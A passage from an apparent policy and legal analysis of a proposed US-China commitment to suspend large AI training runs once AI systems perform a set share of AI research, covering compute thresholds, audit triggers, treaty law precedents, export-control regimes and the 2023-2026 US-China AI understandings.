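| Measure | Training compute, then the risk that audits reveal | Training compute, with some monitoring of capabilities | Training compute, then preparedness for AI risks |
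| Who decides | AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | A new organisation proposes conditions and the governments agree to them |
| When governments consent | On joining | On joining, and again within 30 days of an urgent change | On joining, and again before the limits relax |
| How it ends | No exit clause | Unlimited duration; a country can leave on 12 months' notice | After five years, with an optional two more; a country can leave on four months' notice |

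### What to measure

Compute is a popular measure because officials can count it. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. But compute measures danger only roughly, and researchers disagree about where to set the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used $10^{26}$ for its reporting rule.

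A fixed limit also weakens over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. To keep restricting the same level of capability, governments would have to lower an initial limit $C_0$ after $t$ years to

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

A limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would have to fall to about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ after two years. Under the AI commitment, the limit might have to fall faster, because duty (c) applies only when AI systems are doing much of the research that makes training more efficient.

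The share of research that AI systems perform is closer to what worries the two governments, but it may trigger the duty too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development. After that point, they argue, governments would have to control how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Duty (c) suspends only large training runs, so the systems that pushed a company over the threshold could keep improving its algorithms during the suspension. Negotiators could set a lower threshold or extend the duty to cover the use of AI systems for AI research, though inspectors would find that use much harder to check.

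### Who decides

The institutes in the conditional treaty would have to make a very consequential judgement using immature tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording of a prompt can significantly change a test result, and that Britain's institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. An institute may also have full access only to models developed in its own country, in which case the American institute would usually judge American companies and the other government would have to trust its results. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work.

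The superintelligence agreement relies less on trust, because each country would have its own inspectors on site and receive all the technical body's information. But the vetoes could produce a deadlock. If China supported an emergency cut in the compute limit and the United States opposed it, the old limit would return within 30 days.

The AI commitment would need its own rule for deadlock. If both governments had to agree that a company had crossed the threshold, the company's own government could prevent a suspension by doing nothing. If the suspension began automatically and both had to agree to lift it, delay would favour the government that wanted the suspension, much as it did under the sanctions "snapback" in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The automatic rule would be a much larger promise, because the United States would consent at signature and could not withhold consent later.

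### How the duty ends

A suspension that lasted until the share fell back below the threshold might never end, because companies are unlikely to return work to people once AI systems can do it. Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a suspension. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the agreement altogether. Their exit provisions deal mainly with countries that want to leave early.

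Finke gives most weight to whether a condition for relaxing the limits shows that the risk has fallen. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't show this, and companies could spend the suspension preparing to resume at full speed. If governments waited for a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but experts have not agreed on how much progress is enough.

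He therefore recommends that governments postpone the question. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing them. If the governments could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could withdraw on four months' notice, a period he bases on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that they could leave in time if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Short notice makes it easier for a government to sign but gives its partner less protection.

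For the AI commitment, the governments could set a suspension of, say, six months and use that time to test the company's systems. That would give the company a definite end date, though six months might not be long enough to learn whether the danger had passed.

### Trying a 40 percent threshold

The two governments might set the threshold at 40 percent. Two leading American companies have published figures that seem to show how close they are to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report dated 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person. Two months before OpenAI's report, Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) covered a different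 kind of estimate, made by Anthropic.

| Company and measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Over 40 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Yes |
| OpenAI, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | No |
| OpenAI, success in monitoring training runs | – | 79% | Yes |
| OpenAI, success in writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% | No |
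| Anthropic, research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | No |

Whether OpenAI crossed the threshold would depend on which row the agreement used. But all of its figures are success rates, meaning the proportion of assigned tasks that agents completed, and not shares of the company's research. If staff hand agents a share $h$ of the research and the agents succeed at a rate $s$, AI systems perform roughly $h \times s$ of it. With a success rate of 46 percent, OpenAI would cross the threshold only if its staff gave agents more than 87 percent of the research.

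Even an agreement that used success rates would be easy to manipulate. Suppose that it combined the two groups of tasks by length, and that a share $w$ of the tasks fell in the shorter group. The average success rate, in percent, would be

$$46w + 35(1 - w) = 35 + 11w$$

This exceeds 40 when more than about 45 percent of the tasks are short. A company slightly over the threshold could get back under it by merging short tasks into longer ones, without changing who did the research.

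Anthropic's estimate is closer to a share of research, but it depends on what "led" means. The company used ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. Claude might lead a project on which people worked many of the hours, or work most of the hours on a project that a person led. The 26 percent figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had automated less of its research than OpenAI.

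Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in how companies judge this. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an independent testing group, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had already reached the top of most of the formal tests. Such a survey may be reasonable evidence for a company's internal decision, but it would be a weak basis for ordering that company or a competitor to halt a run that cost billions of dollars.

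A company that defines its own measure can also change it or stop publishing it when the result becomes inconvenient. The companies that disclose the most would be the easiest to suspend. The other government could hardly compare American and Chinese companies if each counted research in its own way.

The figures are also rising quickly. If they keep rising in a straight line, both Anthropic's estimate and OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks would pass 40 percent around December 2026. This forecast is crude, but companies could well be over the threshold before two governments finished negotiating. The suspension would then begin as soon as the agreement took effect, so the duty would no longer be conditional in practice. A threshold of 70 or 80 percent would avoid this but might trigger the suspension too late to be useful.

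### A trigger that officials could check

A better trigger would apply one method to every covered company. It could read as follows:

> A covered company crosses the threshold when AI systems complete, without human help, more than 40 percent of its AI research in a calendar quarter. The unit of research is one hour of work by a skilled person. An auditor approved by both Parties shall examine a random sample of the company's work, using the method in the Annex.

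Counting hours instead of tasks removes most of what a company could gain by splitting or merging tasks. Covering all of its research prevents the company from choosing a favourable category. The auditor would still have to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the AI systems' work, which becomes guesswork when no person could do it. The definition of a covered company would also need to include subsidiaries and contractors, or a company could move its most automated research to them.

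Such an audit would be slow and intrusive, so the governments might want a simpler warning sign, such as spending, to trigger one. OpenAI tracks its use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. Auditors can check a computing bill more easily than decide who led a project. But prices change, and a company that owns its chips can set the price it charges itself, so spending is too unreliable to justify a suspension.

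The three duties could then have different triggers. A jump in spending on agents would require notification, a provisional estimate above 40 percent would let inspectors in, and only a completed audit would start the suspension. The conditional treaty works similarly, since a model's compute determines whether the institutes examine it, and what they find determines whether it is stopped.

Negotiators could also test the method before relying on it. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that test designers first identify the evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause, then work backwards to a test. For the AI commitment, AI systems and human researchers might separately attempt the same set of recent research projects. If officials would not stop a training run after seeing the result, the trigger measures the wrong thing.

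### Why an agreement would not bind companies by itself

A company over the threshold could still ask why a promise between two governments obliged it to stop. An American court would first consider whether the suspension clause was self-executing, meaning judges could apply it without further legislation from Congress.

The distinction can depend on a few words. In Foster v. Neilson (1829), the Supreme Court considered a treaty with Spain under which Spanish land grants in Florida "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read this as a promise that Congress would confirm them later. Four years later, in United States v. Percheman, the Court looked at the Spanish text, concluded that the grants were to "remain" confirmed, and gave the same article immediate effect.

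The leading modern case is Medellín v. Texas (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that Texas courts did not have to follow it because it was not domestic law. The majority read "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action by the political branches. It also noted that the Charter's remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

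President Bush's order to the state courts did not change this. The justices held that a president cannot unilaterally turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law, because that is Congress's responsibility. Members of Congress introduced a bill to carry out the International Court of Justice's ruling, but it did not pass. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

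The dissenting justices argued that the majority looked too hard for explicit wording. Treaties have to work in many legal systems, and most don't specify whether courts can apply them directly. The dissenters thought judges should also consider whether a provision is specific enough for a court to enforce. An exact compute limit might do well on that test. It would do much worse under the majority's approach, because duty (c) provides that "each government" will suspend training, which commits governments to act later.

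Writing the treaty to address companies directly, for example with "no covered company shall conduct a training run above the limit", would help only a little. Lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money without an Act of Congress, and a ban without penalties or inspectors would be weak. The Senate also often declares, when it consents to a treaty, that the treaty is not self-executing.

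In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court described the Chemical Weapons Convention as not self-executing and as creating obligations only for the countries that joined. American companies have to comply because of the 1998 law that implements the convention and the Commerce Department's rules. Prosecutors in Bond had used the 1998 law against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and car, and the Court refused to read the law's broad wording as covering such a local crime. To avoid a similarly narrow reading, Congress would do well to state plainly that an AI law applies to private training runs.

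Duty (c) therefore almost certainly needs implementing legislation. Congress has the power to pass it because the largest AI companies buy chips, sell services and raise money across state and national borders.

### What existing powers could reach

Without a new law, the government could probably get information more easily than it could stop a training run. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could issue a similar one if Congress renewed the relevant parts of the Act, most of which otherwise lapses. Companies might argue that a law about defence supplies does not cover reports on how they automate their research. Still, the Act is probably the best existing legal basis for collecting the information that duty (a) requires.

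The same Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. Officials could in theory order so much computing capacity from a company that it had little left for training. A court would probably be suspicious of contracts whose real purpose was to keep the chips idle, and a company that used only part of its capacity for training might keep training anyway.

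The Communications Act of 1934 gives a president only a weak argument for closing data centres to stop AI training. It lets a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war close facilities for "wire communication". A data centre sends and receives data over wires, but its processors do the training, and Congress wrote the provision for telephone and telegraph networks. The Supreme Court's recent scepticism about finding large powers in old laws weakens the argument further.

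The government could also bargain with companies by making suspension a condition of new federal contracts for AI services. This would work without legislation if the company valued the contracts more than the training run, but a company close to a major advance might not.

### When an international body declares the trigger met

Congress could try to avoid these problems with a short law requiring companies to obey whenever the agreement's international body declared that they had crossed the threshold. The main obstacle is NRDC v. EPA, a 2006 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington.

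The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the member countries agreed were critical. At later meetings, the members set conditions for these exemptions and approved quantities for each country. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency over its exemptions for 2005. The group argued that the members' decisions required the United States to use more of its existing stocks before making or importing more of the pesticide.

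The judges ruled that American courts could not enforce the members' later decisions as law. Otherwise, the court reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed countries to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. Either would raise serious constitutional problems, so the judges interpreted the Clean Air Act to avoid them. The decisions might still matter politically and diplomatically.

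The court declined to assume that Congress had given domestic force to an international body's decisions, but it did not hold that Congress could never do so. Supporters of stronger international bodies can argue that Congress consents to the procedure in advance, and that technical limits would otherwise become outdated. Since the 1930s, the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for giving away too much legislative power, and in 2025 it upheld the fees that pay for a federal telephone and internet subsidy. But those cases concerned power given to American officials or private groups under their control. Giving power to an international body is harder to defend because no American voter, president or court controls it.

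The risk is greater when the body makes new rules than when it applies existing ones. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 30 percent would impose a new rule on companies that had obeyed the old one, whereas finding that a company's share is 43 percent only applies the existing threshold. The conditional treaty carries the most risk of the three proposals, since the institutes would both revise the threshold and decide which risks are unacceptable. Under the superintelligence agreement, the technical body's director could impose a stricter compute limit for up to 30 days, and an American veto would reduce this risk but not remove it. Finke's design raises fewer difficulties because the governments would agree on the new conditions, and those conditions would mostly free companies from restrictions.

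NRDC v. EPA suggests that an international body's declaration under the AI commitment would not oblige an American company to stop unless Congress had said very clearly that it would, and even a clear statement from Congress might not be enough.

### Three ways to give the trigger domestic force

Congress could write the trigger into law, have an American official make the finding, or vote when a company crosses the threshold.

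| Approach | What starts the suspension | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a statute | The audit result | Days | Congress must change the law when the method goes out of date |
| Finding by a US official | The official's decision | Days or weeks | The official may delay or refuse |
| Vote at activation | A new Act of Congress | Weeks or longer | Training continues if Congress does nothing |

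#### Writing the trigger into law

A statute could repeat the 40 percent threshold, the method and the compute limit. Companies would know their duties in advance, and the international body could not change them. But the method would probably need frequent revision, and every change would require another Act.

The Clean Air Act contains a partial solution. Congress wrote its own timetable for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and told the EPA to speed it up by regulation if the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a faster one. An AI law could similarly require an American agency to consider each change to the agreed method and issue its own rule. Companies would have to obey the American rule, which they could comment on beforehand and challenge in court.

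#### A finding by an American official

Congress has used official findings as triggers for more than two centuries. In 1810, during the Napoleonic Wars, it provided that if either Britain or France stopped interfering with American shipping, trade restrictions would return against the other. President James Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, which revived the restrictions on Britain. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in The Brig Aurora (1813) because Congress had made the rule and the president only had to announce that the condition had been met.

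Madison's finding may well have been wrong. He relied on a French letter promising to lift Napoleon's decrees, but France went on seizing American ships. An official judging a Chinese company's share of automated research from a Chinese report would face the same difficulty, which is a strong reason to have inspectors.

Officials can also avoid making a finding. In 1999 campaigners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The law required the agency to do so if it judged that the gases endangered health or welfare. The agency refused, the Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider in 2007, and it made the finding in December 2009. An AI law could prevent such delays, for example by giving the secretary of commerce 14 days after an audit to decide and automatically starting a temporary suspension if the secretary missed the deadline.

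The company could then challenge the finding in court. Judges would probably uphold a careful finding based on an approved audit, but they might block the suspension while they considered the case. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a quick hearing and setting a short time limit for lawsuits. It should also decide whether to compensate companies. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, which suggests a temporary suspension of training would not either. A company that lost most of the value of an expensive training run might still have a claim.

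#### A vote at activation

A fresh vote would avoid the delegation problem because Congress would make the rule itself. But it would cause the same delays as the second vote that senators might demand as a condition of approving a treaty, and a president who opposed the suspension could veto the result.

#### Combining the three

The most workable law would probably combine the approaches. Congress would set the threshold and the penalties, the secretary of commerce would make the finding, and a later vote could lengthen or end the suspension. The international body's auditors would supply evidence and start the secretary's 14-day period, but would not give orders to American companies.

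The secretary might still disagree with the auditors. If the agreement made the auditors' finding final, the United States would be bound to a suspension that its own law did not require. Negotiators could avoid this by making each government's own finding the trigger and requiring it to publish its reasons and consult the other side. The other government would have to accept that an American official could decline to make the finding, so it would probably want the right to end its own suspension if that happened.

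## Turning a political statement into a binding obligation

If the two governments signed the AI commitment only as a political text, they could still make some or all of it binding later, which lawyers call hardening. According to the Congressional Research Service, non-binding texts sometimes set out the terms that governments expect to put into a later agreement.

In American practice, a promise often becomes binding on companies under domestic law without becoming binding between governments.

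### Four routes to a harder promise

Congress can copy the promise into a statute. That takes a majority in both houses, usually 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature, but it does not need the other government's consent. Congress did this for the Kimberley Process, a legally non-binding 2002 scheme in which governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebel wars. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 bans trade in rough diamonds that have not gone through the scheme's controls, so American importers can be punished for ignoring them.

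The president can also conclude an executive agreement on the same subject. The other government has to agree again, this time to be legally bound, and American officials need legal authority for what they promise. President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did this after their Geneva summit in November 1985, where they announced that experts would study special centres for reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. In September 1987 their foreign ministers signed a binding agreement that set up a centre in each capital, with a direct link for sending notifications. It took effect on signature, 22 months after the summit, without a Senate vote.

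A treaty can replace the political statement if two-thirds of the Senate agrees. In November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced in Vladivostok that each country would keep no more than 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. Negotiators based the SALT II treaty on that understanding, and President Carter signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway, so the limits were again only a political commitment, which President Reagan abandoned in 1986.

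The treaty route worked much better in 2002. President George W. Bush had announced the previous November that the United States would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and he saw no need for a treaty. President Putin wanted the cuts to be binding, and senior senators Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms insisted that the Senate have a role. In May 2002, Bush and Putin signed a treaty with the same numbers, and the Senate approved it unanimously ten months later.

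Finally, agencies can carry out the promise by regulation while it stays non-binding under international law. Congress does not need to pass a new law if an existing statute covers the subject. An agency must usually publish a proposal and consider comments before it issues a final rule. Companies then have to comply with the rule, but the other government has no legal claim if the agency later changes or repeals it.

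| Route | What the United States needs | New duty between states? | New duty on companies? | Best fit in the AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An Act of Congress | No | Yes | Inspection and suspension |
| Executive agreement | The other government's consent and legal authority for the promise | Yes | Not by itself | Notification |
| Treaty | The other government's consent and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Usually only with a further Act | All three duties, if the votes exist |
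| Regulation | A statute that already covers the subject | No | Yes, within the limits of that statute | Reports from companies to the government |

A single Act could combine these routes by approving a binding agreement and giving officials the power to enforce it. Congress and the agencies can also act without a binding agreement, as they did for two export regimes based on political commitments.

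### Missile exports and the 1990 sanctions law

On 16 April 1987, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. It was a shared policy, not a treaty, and had no inspectors or penalties. The governments published guidelines and an annex of sensitive equipment. Each government would begin with a "strong presumption" against exporting any missile that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear weapon required. They would judge exports of less sensitive parts case by case.

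Congress added penalties in November 1990, through a section of the annual defence law. For a foreign company, the law works as follows:

1. The president determines that the company knowingly traded in equipment on the annex and so helped a country outside the regime to build missiles.
2. The president must then bar the company from missile-related US government contracts and export licences for two years. If it traded in complete missiles or their main subsystems, the bar covers all government contracts and all licences for arms.
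3. If the trade substantially helped the other country's missile programme, the president must also ban imports of the company's products.
4. The president can waive these sanctions if a waiver is essential to national security.

American companies face similar penalties. Congress had therefore turned a political text into a conditional obligation. An official determines whether the triggering condition has been met and, if it has, must normally impose the specified consequence.

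The law also affected countries that had never joined the regime, and the United States used it to obtain political promises from China. In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 missiles. It lifted them in March 1992 after China promised to observe the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in August 1993 and lifted those after China promised in October 1994 not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold.

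The weakness of the mandatory sanctions was that they depended on a finding by the president. American intelligence agencies had reportedly traced complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan during the 1990s, but the Clinton administration did not formally determine that Chinese companies had supplied missile equipment until November 2000. It waived the resulting sanctions at once because China had just made a new promise on missile exports. Officials had avoided the sanctions for years by not making the finding, much as the EPA long avoided making its finding on greenhouse gases.

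#### What the missile regime left soft

The duties between the governments did not become legally binding. The 1990 law exempts an export that another member of the regime has authorised under its own laws, so it does not punish a company for a sale that its government approved in breach of the shared guidelines.

The United States has also used this freedom. Some large drones exceed the regime's range and payload limits, so they were subject to the strong presumption against export. American officials tried for about two years to persuade the other members to relax the rule. When they failed, the Trump administration announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. Other members could object to the new reading but had no legal claim.

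Congress could copy the 1990 law for AI by denying chips and federal contracts to any foreign company that trained models above the compute limit. But the threat would work only if the company wanted what the United States could withhold. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. China would therefore lose less from new sanctions than a country that still had full access to American chips.

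The law's definition of the regime includes "any amendments thereto", so the member governments can change which exports lead to sanctions by amending the list. This resembles the delegation problem in the methyl bromide case, although the regime works by consensus, so the United States can block any change.

### The Wassenaar lists and American regulation

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 governments set up in 1996, covers a much wider range of goods. It replaced a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which do not include China, agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Under the founding document, members apply the lists at their "national discretion", so each decides which sales to allow.

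American companies have much less discretion. The Commerce Department copies changes to the dual-use list into its own control list by publishing a rule. Someone who wilfully exports a listed item without a required licence can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The department's authority comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also exempts it from the usual duty to invite public comments. A change that diplomats agree at their annual meeting in Vienna can therefore bind American exporters within months, without a vote in Congress.

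Turning a political commitment into binding law can also take far longer. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added software for breaking into computers to their control list, and the European Union applied the new controls about a year later. The US Commerce Department chose to invite comments on its draft rule in May 2015. Security researchers objected that they would need licences to discuss software flaws with colleagues abroad. The department dropped the draft, American negotiators persuaded the other members to narrow the controls in 2017, and the US rule took effect only in March 2022.

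The United States was only late under Wassenaar, but a binding agreement with a one-year deadline would have put it in breach for more than seven years. The delay probably produced a better rule, since the researchers had found a real flaw in the original text. A similar delay would be much less acceptable for duty (c), because a company could finish many training runs while officials rewrote a definition.

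Disagreement among the members can also stop the lists from changing. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, and consensus on new technologies became much harder after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the Commerce Department added to companies' duties without waiting for the members to agree, by introducing export controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. It eased the licence requirement for exports to countries that adopted equivalent rules.

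Both regimes show that a non-binding text can lead to strict domestic rules. But they deal mainly with exports, where officials already license sales and can stop goods at the border. Duty (c) concerns a computation inside an American data centre, which need not involve an export. The export regimes are therefore a good precedent for sanctions on foreign AI companies but a weak one for suspending training by domestic companies.

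### The understandings between the United States and China

China's promises would matter more to the AI commitment than any other government's. Its leaders have reached several political understandings on AI with American presidents since 2023, and these show how slowly such promises can develop.

#### From San Francisco to Lima

President Biden and President Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and global governance, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two sides issued no joint statement,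 and a planned second round did not take place.

In November 2024 the two presidents met again in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own published summary of the meeting. This is the most precise of the understandings so far because it names a specific decision and rules out leaving it to a machine. It changed little for the United States, which had already committed in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keeping a human "in the loop". Neither government appears to have proposed a binding version or a way to check compliance.

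#### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman announced this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments had first agreed to talks two and a half years earlier, and the new agreement was, in substance, to hold more talks.

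In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes part of the momentum for a protocol on AI misuse and crisis communication to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. Beijing worried that American companies could develop such systems and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a stronger incentive to support the protocol, although it also wants to develop AI agents quickly.

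The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents.

The governments described this agreement in separate documents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet on a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers only to artificial intelligence. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's statement as one page long with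 few details. The title of a blog post by Mark (2026), *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper*, suggests there may be a fuller document, but neither government seems to have published one.

The channel's two names could lead to a dispute over what it covers if the governments made it binding. If a fairly simple AI system managing a Chinese port failed and disrupted shipping, China might call that an AI incident, while an American lawyer could deny that the system was "super intelligence".

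The channel also lacks most of the details that make duty (a) precise. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent later said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

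Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November") that the channel must not remain a verbal arrangement. It called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to report. The drafters of duty (a) would have to answer similar questions. The account does not speak officially for the Chinese government, but its views suggest that Beijing might consider a detailed text.

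The White House has been more guarded. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan's article reports. That leaves room for an exchange of warnings but not for an international body with power over American companies.

#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, cited no written text.

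In the same interview, Bessent described the understanding in two ways. His phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target. But he also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Under that second version, an officer could approve an attack and let AI systems choose thousands of targets within it. A binding text would have to settle which version the two presidents meant. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

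Trump also told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of the phrase. Without a definition, even the two presidents could not tell whether either had broken the promise.

#### Whether the November dialogue took place

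There is no public confirmation that the US and Chinese governments held the AI dialogue planned for November. On 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

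The governments may have counted the presidents' own discussion as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. In either case, neither the United States nor China would be in breach, because the promise to meet was political. A binding agreement could at least have required them to meet by a fixed date and say who attended.

| Date | Public record | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
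| November 2023 | Each government's own account | Begin talks on AI | One meeting, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| November 2024 | Each government's own account | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No binding version |
| May 2026 | Statements by officials | Hold a dialogue on AI | A first session in September |
| September 2026 | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese statement | Continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | No published threshold, deadline or staffing; November session unconfirmed |
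| November 2026 | Remarks by Trump and Bessent | Human involvement in military decisions; "minimum guardrails" | No published definition or explanation |

The promises have covered broader subjects since 2023 but have not become much firmer. The incident channel is the main exception, because it would give officials a practical task. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but the public knows less about what it means.

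#### How these promises could harden

The incident channel is the easiest of these promises to make binding, and the 1987 agreement on nuclear risk centres is a close model. The governments would name an office in each country, define which incidents must be reported and set a deadline for reporting them. As with duty (a), the president could probably accept those terms through an executive agreement. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications, which Fortune's report also mentions, might offer a format, though it could be non-binding too.

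As commander of the armed forces, the president could make the Shenzhen promise binding on them without a new statute. A Defense Department directive of January 2023 already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, and Trump could order the military to observe a stricter rule. Making that rule a binding obligation to China might be harder, because a ban on certain autonomous operations could count as a militarily significant limit on the armed forces, which section 2573(b) allows only through a treaty or an Act of Congress.

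Neither step would cover duties (b) and (c). The United States and China have discussed warnings, testing and military use, but none of the public accounts mentions inspectors in company data centres or a point at which training must stop.

### How much the two-thirds rule explains

Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway's 2023 study provides the most extensive evidence on non-binding US agreements. They assembled two databases with more than 3,000 of these agreements, one covering joint statements and communiqués and the other covering formal agreements such as memoranda of understanding. They had to request many of the formal agreements from agencies under freedom-of-information law.

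The study showed that presidents and agencies use such texts on a large scale and for important subjects. The researchers could not count them all because no office had kept a central record. The Defense Department later reported more than 6,000 of its own, which suggests that the two databases contain less than half of the total. Agencies are also more likely to have lost older documents, which makes growth over time hard to measure. The researchers counted agreements but did not track what happened to each one, so their figures do not show what share later became binding.

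#### Presidents get enough without the Senate

Some people think the two-thirds rule keeps promises non-binding because presidents can get most of what they want without a treaty, and so have little reason to take a year to find 67 votes when they could announce a deal this week. The Paris climate negotiators' decision to leave emissions targets non-binding fits this explanation. So does the growing use of non-binding texts as binding agreements have declined, a pattern reported by academic researchers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

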